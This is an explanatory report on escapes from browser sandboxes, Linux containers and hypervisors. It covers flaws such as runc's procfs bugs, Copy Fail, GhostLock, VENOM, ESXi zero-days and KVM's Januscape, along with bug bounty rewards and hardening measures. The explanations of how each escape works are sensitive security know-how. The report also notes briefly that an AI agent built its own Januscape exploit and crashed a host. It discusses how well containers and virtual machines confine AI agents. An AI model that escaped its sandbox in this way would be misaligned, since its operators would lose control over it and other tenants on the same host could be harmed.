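Google published little about how attackers used these flaws. Markovic (2026), in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, notes that the company usually withholds details until most users have the fix. Each notice covers a single flaw, so readers can't tell from it whether the attackers also escaped the sandbox. Some attackers may not have needed to escape, because they wanted only the data of the site whose renderer they controlled.

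### Contests and bounties

The clearest public escape of 2026 from a fully patched desktop browser came at Pwn2Own Berlin. Childs recorded that Orange Tsai of the DEVCORE research team escaped Microsoft Edge's sandbox on the first day by chaining four logic bugs, winning $175,000. In a logic bug, the program carries out its instructions correctly but the instructions allow something they shouldn't, so defences against memory corruption don't stop it. Edge is built on Chromium, but Childs didn't record whether the four bugs were in the shared code or in Microsoft's additions.

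Neither of the two Safari entries that Childs listed on the second day succeeded. One team ran out of time and the other withdrew. Both had entered for the renderer alone, so neither would have tested Safari's outer sandbox. The same was true of the three Firefox entries over the first two days. Two teams withdrew, and the third couldn't get its exploit working in time. Chrome doesn't appear among the attempts on either day, but this is weak evidence of its strength, because Google pays $75,000 more for a full chain than the contest does and doesn't require a ten-minute demonstration.

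Google has offered extra money for sandbox escapes since at least 2012, when the Chromium Blog listed exploits that started in a renderer and took over the browser process among those eligible for a bonus. The highest Chrome reward of 2024 was $100,115, for a way past MiraclePtr, a defence that makes use-after-free flaws harder to exploit. Google then raised its offer, and in 2025 it paid $250,000 for CVE-2025-4609, the maximum reward for a Chrome sandbox escape according to SecurityWeek. The flaw was in how Chrome's message system on Windows passed on its record of which processes to trust. Google's panel called it a "very complex logic bug". The researcher's exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the system in 70–80% of attempts, according to Security Affairs' *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*.

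SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid more than $3.7 million for Chrome flaws that year, including $250,000 rewards to researchers who demonstrated full-chain escapes. These researchers took their exploits to Google rather than to a spyware company, but they started from the same position as an attacker.

Google has since widened the gap between its lowest and highest rewards for Chrome flaws. In 2026 it cut the base reward for memory-safety flaws to $500 and dropped some bonuses for exploits inside the renderer, citing a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It kept the $250,000 maximum for a full chain that takes over the browser process. An exploit that also defeats MiraclePtr can earn a bonus of up to $250,128, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to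 $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

Markovic's report shows how little a renderer flaw may earn by itself. A researcher in Seoul received $2,500 for reporting the V8 flaw that Google fixed in September. Attackers had an exploit for the same flaw. The hundredfold difference between this reward and the one for a full chain exaggerates how much harder an escape is, since a full chain includes several flaws and a finished exploit, while the researcher may have submitted only a description of one flaw. Still, Google's prices imply that it regards control of a renderer as common and escape as rare.

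### Fewer attacks or better-hidden ones

Charrier and colleagues acknowledge that browsers may have made up so few of the zero-days detected in 2025 because defences improved, because attackers hid better, or both. The number of detected attacks doesn't show how much each contributed. That number may also have stopped falling. Their figures imply at most eight exploited zero-days across all browsers in 2025, and Chrome alone had reached eight by 10 November 2026, although the two counts may follow different rules.

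The structure of the exploit chains is better evidence that hardening works. Attackers have no reason to add a stage they don't need, so DarkSword's two steps between WebContent and the kernel suggest that direct attacks had become harder. The V8 heap sandbox should have a similar effect on Chrome. This evidence holds even if investigators miss some attacks, as long as the chains they catch are typical. They may not be, because a group with a shorter or more elegant chain may also be better at hiding it.

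There is also good evidence that attackers hide their exploits. When Coruna was used against Ukraine, its operators sent it only to selected iPhone users in one region, and the kit stopped running if it detected Lockdown Mode or private browsing. Its exploits may have failed in Lockdown Mode, or its developers may have wanted to avoid the most cautious targets. Some of DarkSword's users encrypted the exploits in transit, and two of the groups deployed spyware that deleted crash reports. Google's analysts captured only parts of Coruna in February 2025. They recovered the complete kit at the end of the year, after criminals had put it on a large number of fake Chinese finance websites and one of them had mistakenly used a version that exposed the exploits' internal names. Of the kit's 23 exploits, 11 had no CVE number in the analysts' list, so a count of catalogued flaws would have missed nearly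 half of them.

Some attackers have bypassed the browser entirely. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that targeted a Samsung service which scanned pictures on the phone. Samsung had not given the image-reading code its own sandbox. One memory-corruption flaw gave the attackers access to all the phone's images and videos without a browser or kernel exploit. Browser makers may therefore succeed in reducing browser attacks without making phones much safer.

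Hardening also deters the developers of an exploit chain more than it deters later users. Coruna passed from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals who stole cryptocurrency. Google's analysts don't know how it spread, but they suspect an active market in second-hand exploits. Each new sandbox layer makes a chain more expensive to develop, but a group that later buys or copies the chain may pay far less and can still use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

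## Containers and the shared Linux kernel

Developers use Docker to build and run containers, and companies use Kubernetes to manage them across many servers. Attackers can escape from a container by exploiting a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host or in the privileged software that sets it up. Between April and August 2026, researchers disclosed at least four kernel flaws that could let code escape from a container. Attackers can also escape if a container is carelessly configured, such as with full privileges or access to Docker's control socket.

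### How Linux builds a container

A Linux container is an ordinary process running under several separate limits. Linux has no single feature that makes a container, so a program called a container runtime starts the process and has the kernel apply each limit. CRA Guide, an online security handbook, therefore recommends thinking of containers as sandboxed processes instead of lightweight virtual machines.

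Namespaces control what the process can see, so contained code normally can't refer to a file that exists only on the host. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time the container can use. Capabilities split the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate permissions, such as changing network settings, and the runtime withholds the most dangerous ones. Seccomp makes the kernel reject any system call that the container's profile doesn't allow. NCC Group, a security company, describes two further layers. Mandatory access control systems, such as AppArmor and SELinux, enforce extra rules about what a process may access, and user namespaces can make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it.

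The kernel enforces all of these limits and keeps the records behind them in its own memory. An attacker who takes control of the kernel through a flaw in a permitted system call can therefore rewrite those records and give the container access to the host's files and all of root's powers. Seccomp helps only if the profile blocks a call that the attack needs. Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in the software and hardware that containers depend on, but an attacker needs only one that works on the target machine.

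### Escapes through the runtime

Docker and Kubernetes usually start containers with a program called runc. It normally runs as root on the host, but it has to work with files from inside the container. An attacker who replaces one of those files at the right moment may get runc to read or write something that code in the container couldn't access directly.

CVE-2019-5736 let code inside a container overwrite the host's copy of runc while runc was entering the container. The next time the host used runc, it ran the attacker's version as root. In CVE-2024-21626, runc failed to close a handle to a directory on the host before starting the contained program, which could then use the handle to reach the host's files. According to an essay on longform.social, both flaws affected containers that operators had configured correctly.

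In November 2025, runc's developers announced three more flaws in runc (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*). All three involve special files through which programs read and change the kernel's settings. Some of these settings can make the kernel run a program on the host with full rights, so runc blocks access to them when it prepares a container. It did this partly by covering dangerous files with a harmless substitute from inside the container. In the first flaw, an attacker could swap the substitute for a link to a kernel file, and runc would then make that file writable. The second flaw allowed a similar swap involving the container's console.

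The third flaw let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. When runc tried to apply AppArmor or SELinux rules to a container, the attacker could send the write to a different file, so the rules never took effect. This removed a defence that might have stopped the other two attacks. The attacker could also redirect a write to change a dangerous kernel setting directly.

runc's developers had fixed a simpler version of the third flaw in 2019. Their fix checked that runc was writing to a genuine kernel file, but not that it was the right one. Sarai writes that they knew about this gap and had discussed it at conferences, but the flaw came to light before they had finished a more thorough fix. The November release needed more than 20 patches. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws, which Sarai describes as very easy mistakes to make.

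According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker had to start a container with a custom arrangement of attached files and directories, which can be included in the build instructions for a container image (the package of files from which a container starts). A program confined to an existing container couldn't start such a container by itself. The risk was greater for services that build or run strangers' images, and would also apply to an AI agent with permission to build its own. OODA Loop's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* recorded no attacks using the flaws at the time.

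The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is another privileged helper. It gives containers access to the host's graphics processors, which most AI work needs, by attaching devices and driver files from the host. CVE-2024-0132 was a flaw in which the toolkit checked a file and used it slightly later, so a malicious image could swap the file in between and reach the host's files. NVIDIA's September 2024 fix was incomplete, and the company had to work on the problem again with Wiz, the security firm that had reported it (iThome's *容器逃逸*).

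At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, an IBM researcher who uses the name chompie broke the toolkit with a single bug and won $50,000. Childs didn't record what kind of bug it was. Another team, from Interrupt Labs, couldn't get its exploit working in time. The escape from Microsoft Edge on the same day took four bugs. The toolkit therefore probably had fewer layers of defence than Edge, though the number of bugs is only a rough measure of difficulty. Flaws like these matter most on AI servers where several customers' containers share a host. A customer who escaped a container and gained root on such a server could read other customers' data and models, because only the containers separated them.

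### Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail

A privilege escalation flaw lets an ordinary user become root. It doesn't always allow a container escape, because code inside the container may be unable to reach the flaw, and root inside a container may have few powers outside it. Flaws that let users change files they only have permission to read have been especially useful both for becoming root and for escaping containers.

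The best-known early examples are Dirty COW, from 2016, and Dirty Pipe, from 2022. Dirty COW relied on a race condition, so an attacker might need several attempts and could crash the machine. Dirty Pipe exploited an error in how the kernel marked data passing between programs, and it worked only on kernel versions 5.8 and later, according to copy.fail, a website by the discoverers of a related flaw. The monitoring company Datadog published a container escape that used Dirty Pipe.

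The security company Theori disclosed the related flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), on 29 April 2026. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a change developers made in 2017 to speed up the kernel's cryptography code. The kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and programs that open a file normally receive this cached copy. Copy Fail let any user write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read, and repeat this to make larger changes. The file on disk stayed the same, so many integrity checks would miss the attack.

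Copy Fail involved no race condition, and its discoverers put its reliability at 100%, compared with 30–80% per attempt for a typical Linux privilege escalation. A researcher at Theori suspected that this kind of error might exist. The company's AI tool then searched the kernel's whole cryptography section in about an hour and found it.

Containers on the same host share one page cache. Many also use the same underlying files, such as a standard copy of Debian Linux or Python, and the kernel can keep a single cached copy for all of them. A container that changes one of these files in the normal way gets a private copy. Im (2026) demonstrated in *Copy Fail* that a container with no special privileges could bypass that step and alter a Python file that a different customer's container would later load. The two containers could come from different images as long as they shared the layer of files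 that held the target.

Im also gained root on the host of an Amazon Kubernetes server by exploiting a change to runc's 2019 fix. The original fix made a temporary copy of runc for each launch, so code in a container couldn't overwrite the real one. runc's developers later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's runc program to save memory. But that view and the host's program share cached contents, so Copy Fail could change what the host would run next.

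None of the standard container limits prevented this. Namespaces don't divide the page cache, and the attack needs no capabilities and almost no memory or processor time. Schneier (2026), in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, notes that neither the default seccomp profile nor Kubernetes's strictest standard security setting blocked the system call the attack uses.

### More kernel flaws in 2026

Just over a week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code. Like Copy Fail, these flaws let an attacker corrupt cached files, and The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that they allow container escape. Edera, which sells stronger isolation for containers, examined Amazon's Kubernetes service and reported in its own *Dirty Frag* that a container with default seccomp settings could reach all the code the attack needed.

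In October, researchers disclosed another flaw of the same kind, in code that the fix for Dirty Frag had missed. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the support company TuxCare used a public exploit to gain root on several versions of Linux. The article doesn't describe a container escape, but the shared page cache makes one plausible. Developers had known about this class of flaw since at least Dirty Pipe but still hadn't found every place in the kernel where it occurred.

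The kernel also contained older flaws of other kinds. *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026) described SCTPhantom, a flaw disclosed in August in the code for the SCTP network protocol. It had been in the kernel for 18 years and let attackers gain root access and escape from containers. In late November, *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported NFS2ROOT, a 12-year-old memory-corruption flaw that allows privilege escalation. It isn't yet clear whether it works from inside a container.

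Attackers have used some of these kernel flaws in real attacks. By 8 May, one day after Dirty Frag was published, Microsoft had seen activity involving it while investigating machines that intruders had already entered (Field Effect's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel vulnerability disclosed, active exploitation observed*). The University of Toronto passed on a report of attacks using Copy Fail within a day of its disclosure. In June, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old flaw in cgroups, and iThome lists that warning among its reports on container escapes. These reports don't establish how often the attackers started inside a container. An intruder on an ordinary server can use the same exploit to go from a limited account to root.

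### Google's kernelCTF

Google has paid researchers for Linux kernel exploits since 2020, and in June 2023 it renamed this part of its bounty programme kernelCTF. Entrants connect to a Google server as an ordinary user and must exploit the kernel to read a secret text that only a more privileged user can reach. They may use flaws that are already publicly known (n-days) as well as new ones (zero-days). They must publish their exploits, so kernelCTF is an unusually good source on how attackers get past the kernel's defences.

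An early version of Google's rules described three kinds of target. The main one was the latest long-term version of Linux, with two often-attacked features switched off. The second had experimental defences that an exploit had to clearly defeat. The third was close to the kernel in Google's Kubernetes service and had both features switched on. Google upgraded the main target every two to four weeks and paid only the first entrant to exploit each version.

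The base reward for the main target was $21,337, with bonuses of $10,000 for an exploit that worked at least 90% of the time, $20,000 for one that worked without user namespaces, and $20,000 for one that used a zero-day. An exploit that also worked on the third target could earn up to $21,000 for that target.

*Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reports that by June 2023 Google had received 42 exploits and paid out $1.8 million. In the previous year, 60% of submissions had attacked io_uring, a fairly new feature that lets programs efficiently send the kernel many requests for file and network operations. io_uring accounted for about $1 million of the payments, and every exploit that got past Google's experimental defences used it. Google disabled it in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it. The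 main kernelCTF target excludes io_uring and nftables, which filters network traffic.

Researchers then succeeded through other parts of the kernel. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a container escape that one of the company's researchers submitted to kernelCTF. The escape used CVE-2025-38617, a race condition that had been in the kernel's code for capturing network traffic since 2005, and defeated two of the newer memory defences on Google's hardened target. The attacker needed a networking capability that ordinary users lack, but could get it by creating a user namespace.

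GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a use-after-free in the code that lets parts of a program wait for one another, and it had been in Linux since 2011. Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) confirms that an attacker needs neither capabilities nor user namespaces. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, the exploit is 97% reliable and takes about five seconds. Operators can disable io_uring without breaking most programs, but this waiting mechanism is so basic that the Openwall developer Solar Designer (2026) saw "no good mitigation" apart from updating the kernel.

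Arghire reported in *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google* that GhostLock's finders demonstrated a container escape in kernelCTF and received $92,337. Under kernelCTF's early rules, the main target's base reward, its three bonuses and the top reward for the third target add up to exactly that amount. If those rates still applied, the finders earned every bonus.

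Switching off io_uring removed the researchers' favourite route but didn't stop them. It may still have made their work much harder. Calif's exploit had to win two race conditions and gain control of the kernel in four stages.

### How much hardening helps

Several organisations that build or run containers warn against relying on them alone. Aqua Security quotes Google's statement that "A container isn't a strong security boundary". According to Sarai, the developers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws. To separate customers who need strong isolation, Im recommends virtual machines or systems such as gVisor, which put a substitute kernel between the contained code and the host's kernel. Both would have stopped Copy Fail, because the contained code would no longer have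 shared the host's page cache.

The longform.social essay objects that people hear this advice and conclude that hardening containers isn't worth the effort. It concedes that default Docker doesn't strongly isolate parties who distrust each other, but argues that a hardened configuration does. The runc flaws of 2025 partly support this argument. Sarai lists user namespaces as a possible defence against the first two flaws and recommends rootless containers against the third, because their runtime runs as an ordinary user and so runc couldn't make most of the harmful writes.

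A rootless container also prevented the public Copy Fail exploit from gaining root access in a test described in dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). But that exploit worked by changing a program that runs as root, so the test doesn't rule out Im's other attack, which alters a cached file that another container uses. Running containers rootless limits what an attacker can do with an altered page cache but doesn't fix the flaw that lets them alter it.

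User namespaces also create a risk, because an ordinary user inside a new one can hold some of root's capabilities and so reach kernel code that is normally closed to them, as in Calif's exploit. The security company Sysdig suggested restricting user namespaces to block the public exploit for October's flaw, but noted that rootless containers depend on them. An operator can reduce this conflict by using a user namespace to set up the container, then using seccomp to stop the contained program from creating more.

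A custom seccomp profile that allowed only the system calls a program used could have blocked Copy Fail completely, even before anyone knew about the flaw. Im writes that most production programs don't need the call that the exploit relied on. This protection against unknown flaws is the best argument for hardening, but such a profile works better for a web server, which does the same few things every day, than for an AI agent that installs software and runs whatever tools a task requires. It also wouldn't help against a flaw like GhostLock, because so many programs need the calls involved.

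*Security Standard Containerisation*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, also sets minimum hardening measures beyond the container itself, covering the host, the software that manages containers, the images, and the registry that stores them. Host updates matter most against kernel flaws. Days before Dirty Frag appeared, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI tools exposed old flaws in widely used software.

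Some cloud companies don't rely on the container boundary. CRA Guide says Amazon and the hosting company Fly run customers' containers inside microVMs without advertising it, so a customer who compromises the kernel beneath a container still has to get past a hypervisor.

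## Virtual machines and hypervisors

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel with a flaw like GhostLock still controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit the hypervisor or one of its simulated devices. Researchers have escaped from VMware, Xen and KVM guests this way, and attackers have escaped from VMware's server product, ESXi, in real intrusions. Most published escapes began in a simulated device. No major cloud company appears to have confirmed an attack in which one customer reached another's virtual machine through the hypervisor.

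### How a guest runs

Modern processors have a mode for guests in which the guest's programs, and most of its kernel, run directly on the processor at almost full speed. The hypervisor decides which parts of the host's memory the guest may use and records this in page tables, which translate the guest's memory addresses into real ones. The processor applies these tables whenever the guest reads or writes memory, so the guest normally can't reach memory outside its share.

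When a guest attempts an operation that needs the hypervisor, such as sending a command to a disk or changing certain processor settings, the processor suspends the guest and switches to the hypervisor's code. This is called a VM exit. The hypervisor identifies the operation, carries it out or imitates it, and lets the guest continue. Most of the attack surface is in the code that handles these requests, because it interprets data that the guest prepared.

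Wilhelm (2021), then a researcher at Google's Project Zero, explains that this code has two parts in KVM. KVM itself is part of the host's kernel and handles the processor, memory and a few devices that need fast responses. An ordinary program, traditionally QEMU, simulates the other devices. Each virtual machine is a single process on the host, so an operator can restrict it like any other program. ESXi similarly gives each virtual machine a process called VMX, which simulates many of the devices and has its own sandbox, according to Huntress' *The Great VM Escape*.

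Simulated devices are hard to write safely. A guest's driver sends a simulated network card lists of packets, as it would a real one, with lengths and memory locations that the guest chose. The simulation must handle these correctly even when they are invalid. A simulated graphics card accepts long sequences of drawing commands, and a simulated USB controller must handle many kinds of device that the guest can reset at any moment. Much of this code is written in C, where one wrong length can let a program overwrite neighbouring memory.

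Wilhelm found that most disclosed KVM-related flaws, and all the public exploits at the time, were in QEMU and its devices. Newer replacements for QEMU, such as Firecracker, have far fewer devices and are written in a memory-safe language.

### VENOM

VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) was a flaw in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike discovered it in 2015, when it was about ten years old, according to SC Magazine's *‘VENOM’ vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes*. Hardly anyone still used floppy disks, but Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, warned that attackers could trigger the flaw even without floppy emulation available. Xen and VirtualBox used some of QEMU's code and were also vulnerable, while VMware and Hyper-V were not.

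The controller stored each command from the guest in a 512-byte buffer and used a counter to track where the next byte should go. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* explains that the controller had handlers for 32 commands. Thirty reset the counter as soon as they finished, but in the other two the reset came late or might not happen at all. The code never checked whether the counter had passed the end of the buffer, so a guest could keep sending bytes and overwrite the memory beyond it. An attacker could use this to take control of the QEMU process on the host.

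Geffner told Fortune (2015) that VENOM "destroys the isolation myth", and ZDNet ran the headline "Bigger than Heartbleed". Within days of the announcement, Wanner (2015) questioned the hype in *VENOM*. Heartbleed, a flaw in web encryption software, had let anyone on the internet read the memory of vulnerable servers, whereas an attacker first needed administrator rights inside a virtual machine on a vulnerable host to exploit VENOM.

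VENOM was still a concern because cloud customers normally have administrator rights on the machines they rent. It also worked in the default configuration of several products, while earlier escapes had tended to affect only one and to need unusual settings, according to Silicon UK's *Venom Virtualisation Vulnerability Could Impact Cloud, Data Centre Security*. The article also reported that nobody had seen an exploit in the wild. No well-documented attack using VENOM seems to have come to light since.

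Early patching probably helped. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability* (2015) describes weeks of work with hypervisor developers and major hosting providers before the announcement. Some hosts also had a second boundary. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) notes that the standard management software on Ubuntu ran QEMU under a special account and restricted it with AppArmor. An attacker who took over QEMU there would have needed another exploit to control the host.

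### Cloudburst, Xen and the first contest escapes

Serious escapes through simulated devices predate VENOM. At the Black Hat security conference in 2009, Kostya Kortchinsky of the company Immunity presented Cloudburst, an attack on VMware's simulated graphics card. Memory-corruption flaws in the card's code let a guest read and write memory in the VMware process on the host. Kortchinsky combined these flaws into a working escape from VMware Workstation, a hypervisor for desktop computers.

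The Xen flaws were in the hypervisor's memory management. Amazon built its cloud on Xen, and many of its early customers used a design called paravirtualisation, in which the guest's kernel is written to run in a virtual machine and calls Xen to change its page tables. Xen has to check each request, because a guest that can write to its own page tables directly can give itself access to any memory in the machine, including other guests'.

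In October 2015, Xen's developers added a page-table check that had been missing for more than six years (CVE-2015-7835). They fixed another error in the page-table checks in July 2016 (CVE-2016-6258). In April 2017 they fixed a third flaw, Xen's failure to properly check an address that a guest supplied when exchanging memory (CVE-2017-7228). All three could let a paravirtualised guest take over the host, and none involved a simulated device, so confining the device code wouldn't have helped. Qubes OS, a desktop system that uses Xen to separate its user's activities, moved most of its virtual machines from paravirtualisation to the processor's own virtualisation features.

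Contestants at Pwn2Own first escaped from a virtual machine in March 2017, when two teams broke VMware Workstation. A team from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 started from a web page, with no code already running in the guest. It chained flaws in Microsoft Edge, the guest's Windows kernel and Workstation, and won $105,000. A Tencent team won $100,000 for an escape that also used three flaws.

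### ESXi and Hyper-V at Pwn2Own

ESXi runs directly on server hardware, without an ordinary operating system beneath it. In May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore company STAR Labs became the first to break ESXi at Pwn2Own, according to the company's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*. Childs refers to more than one ESXi exploit at that contest.

Thach broke ESXi again in May 2026 and won $200,000, made up of a $150,000 basic prize and a $50,000 bonus for crossing between tenants, the customers who share a host. Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, a contestant earned the bonus by taking over the hypervisor and then running code in a second virtual machine on the same host. On a commercial cloud server, that second machine could belong to another company.

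VMware (2026) identified the flaw as an out-of-bounds write in VMXNET3, its simulated network card, and rated it critical. It released a fix on 29 July, more than ten weeks after the contest. A year earlier, VMware's owner, Broadcom (2025), fixed another flaw in the same card, an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Simulated network cards are harder to remove than floppy drives because most virtual machines need a network connection.

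Another flaw from Broadcom's 2025 advisory gives some evidence that ESXi's extra sandbox helps. The flaw, in a simulated storage controller, could let a guest run code in its VMX process. On ESXi, the attacker would have remained inside the VMX sandbox and could have exploited the flaw only in configurations that VMware doesn't support. On the desktop products Workstation and Fusion, it could let the attacker take control of the host machine, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

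Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team ran out of time against ESXi in the 2026 contest, according to Childs. Calì had entered for the same prize and bonus as Thach. Two attempts are too few to give a meaningful success rate.

Nobody claimed the $250,000 prize for Hyper-V. Childs listed only two virtualisation entries in the full schedule, both against ESXi, so nobody was due to attempt Hyper-V or KVM. The organiser had turned away some researchers for lack of space, and one of them may have had a Hyper-V exploit, though it would be odd to reject an entry for the contest's largest prize. The Zero Day Initiative had offered the same amount for Hyper-V in 2025.

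The rules also made the target Hyper-V Client on Windows 11, whereas Microsoft's Azure cloud uses a version of Hyper-V adapted for its own servers. An escape from the client might not work on Azure, and a contest without an escape is little evidence about Azure's security.

The contest record also depends on which products entrants can attack. In 2025, the targets included VirtualBox and VMware Workstation, and STAR Labs escaped from VirtualBox. The organiser removed both targets in 2026, which by itself would lower the number of escapes.

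### The ESXi attacks disclosed in 2025

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker who controlled a guest virtual machine could combine them to take over the ESXi host. Microsoft's threat analysts had reported the flaws, according to Rapid7 (2025).

| Flaw | Class of flaw | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | Out-of-bounds read in the file-sharing feature | Data from the VMX process's memory |
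| CVE-2025-22224 | Race condition in a fast channel between guest and host, leading to an out-of-bounds write | Code execution in the VMX process |
| CVE-2025-22225 | Write to an address of the attacker's choice | Escape from the VMX sandbox into ESXi's kernel |

Attackers need the leaked data because ESXi loads the VMX process at an unpredictable location in memory, and they must know that location to corrupt the right data. The attackers escaped the VMX sandbox, but they needed a third flaw to do so, much as attackers need an extra flaw to escape a browser sandbox.

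Broadcom didn't describe the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure*. The most detailed public account comes from Huntress, a security company that stopped an intrusion in December 2025. The intruders had probably entered through a compromised VPN device, the equipment that lets remote workers connect to a company's network. They used an administrator account for the victim's Windows network to run an ESXi exploit kit on one of the main servers. Huntress has "moderate confidence" that the kit exploited the three flaws from March, and thinks the intruders may have been preparing a ransomware attack.

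The kit contained data for 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. Once on the host, it installed a back door that communicated with the virtual machines through VMware's internal channel instead of the network, so firewalls and network monitoring tools couldn't detect the traffic. To find it, an operator would have had to inspect the ESXi host itself, and many might not have thought to do that.

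The evidence for the exploit's age comes from folder names that its developers accidentally left in the programs. The program that communicated with the back door came from a folder dated 2 November 2023, whose name also mentioned virtual machine escape. The driver containing the exploit came from a folder dated 19 February 2024, more than a year before Broadcom's fix. Part of that folder's name was Chinese for "All version escape – delivery". Huntress concludes that the exploit may have existed as a zero-day for over a year.

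These dates are suggestive, but they don't prove when the developers finished the exploit. Someone could have created a folder in 2024 and kept working in it much later. The driver's folder also refers to ESXi 8.0 Update 3, which VMware didn't release until June 2024, so some of the work was probably later than the date on the folder. The back-door client from 2023 shows that its developers were working on escapes by then, but it contains no exploit code, so it doesn't show that they already had these three flaws.

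The kit came with instructions in English, which led Huntress to suggest that its developers may have meant to sell it. Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, says ransomware groups are also exploiting one of the flaws, CVE-2025-22225, and that CISA has confirmed its use in active campaigns. An ESXi host is attractive to such groups because they can encrypt or steal every virtual machine on it at once.

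### KVM, kvmCTF and Januscape

KVM is the most important hypervisor in the cloud. Wilhelm wrote in 2021 that almost all large providers except Azure used it. A flaw in KVM is especially useful to an attacker because KVM runs in the host's kernel, where no sandbox can contain an exploit. Large providers have generally replaced or heavily modified QEMU but probably make fewer changes to KVM, so one KVM exploit might work against several of them.

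Wilhelm described what was, as far as he knew, the first public escape from KVM that didn't use a flaw in QEMU or a similar program. It involved nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. KVM then has to imitate the processor's virtualisation features for the guest, which requires complicated code. The flaw was that KVM checked some settings in the guest's memory before copying them, so the guest could change them in between.

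Wilhelm took several weeks to turn this into a full escape. The flaw had been exploitable for only about five months when he discovered it, so he thought most real systems weren't affected. His work was still good evidence that attackers could escape from KVM without exploiting a simulated device.

Google opened kvmCTF in 2024 to find more flaws of this kind. Participants book time in a guest on a dedicated physical server and try to attack the host. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) restricts rewards to zero-days in KVM's part of the host kernel, which excludes exploits that use QEMU flaws or n-days. kvmCTF is therefore a narrower and harder test than most real attackers would face.

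Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher behind Dirty Frag, passed that test with Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), for which Google paid $250,000, according to Ars Technica. When a guest uses nested virtualisation, KVM keeps shadow copies of some of its page tables and reuses them where it can to avoid rebuilding them. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM looked for a reusable copy by comparing only the memory addresses, not the type of copy, so it sometimes reused the wrong one. Its records then became inconsistent, and KVM could later write to memory it had already released. The fix added a single condition requiring the type to match as well.

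The flaw had been in Linux since August 2010 and affected both Intel and AMD processors. To exploit it, an attacker needed root access in the guest and a host that allowed nested virtualisation. *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) warned that it threatened public clouds such as Google's and Amazon's. Kim published a demonstration that crashes the host and every virtual machine on it, but withheld the exploit that runs code on the host. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an AI agent that later built its own exploit for the flaw and used it to crash the host.

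Januscape was one of three KVM escapes that Kim published in 2026. Earlier, in June, *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) described the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm processors. It used a race condition in KVM's simulated interrupt controller, which tells a guest when a device needs attention. The third escape, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), used another use-after-free in the code that manages shadow page tables. That bug was present from July 2020 to July 2026, according to *Zapscape* (Kim, 2026).

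Kim released a full exploit for Zapscape that runs on a simulated computer. Attackers would have to adapt it to a real cloud server, but Kim thinks this wouldn't be difficult. The flaw is in KVM, so providers that have written their own replacement for QEMU are also exposed.

Two Amazon engineers also found a flaw in this code through fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026) reported the flaw in March 2026, so Amazon staff were searching for escapes months before Kim published any.

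Wilhelm's flaw, Januscape, Zapscape and the flaw from Amazon all depended on nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. Most guests don't need it, but KVM enabled it by default on Intel and AMD processors when Wilhelm wrote. Switching it off would have protected hosts running untrusted guests from all four flaws. This defence is unusually easy to adopt, although KVM's other code and the simulated devices would remain part of the attack surface.

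Operators who can't switch off nested virtualisation need to update the host's kernel. Updating the guest makes no difference. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says the flaw affected every Ubuntu release. Kim expects more flaws in KVM and advises operators to plan for regular host updates.

### Escapes between cloud customers

There is no well-documented case of an attacker using a hypervisor flaw to move from one customer's virtual machine to another's on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. Thach's ESXi exploit crossed between virtual machines in a contest, and Kim's exploit took over a host in Google's test environment. The ESXi intrusions were real attacks, but the one Huntress described targeted an organisation's own servers.

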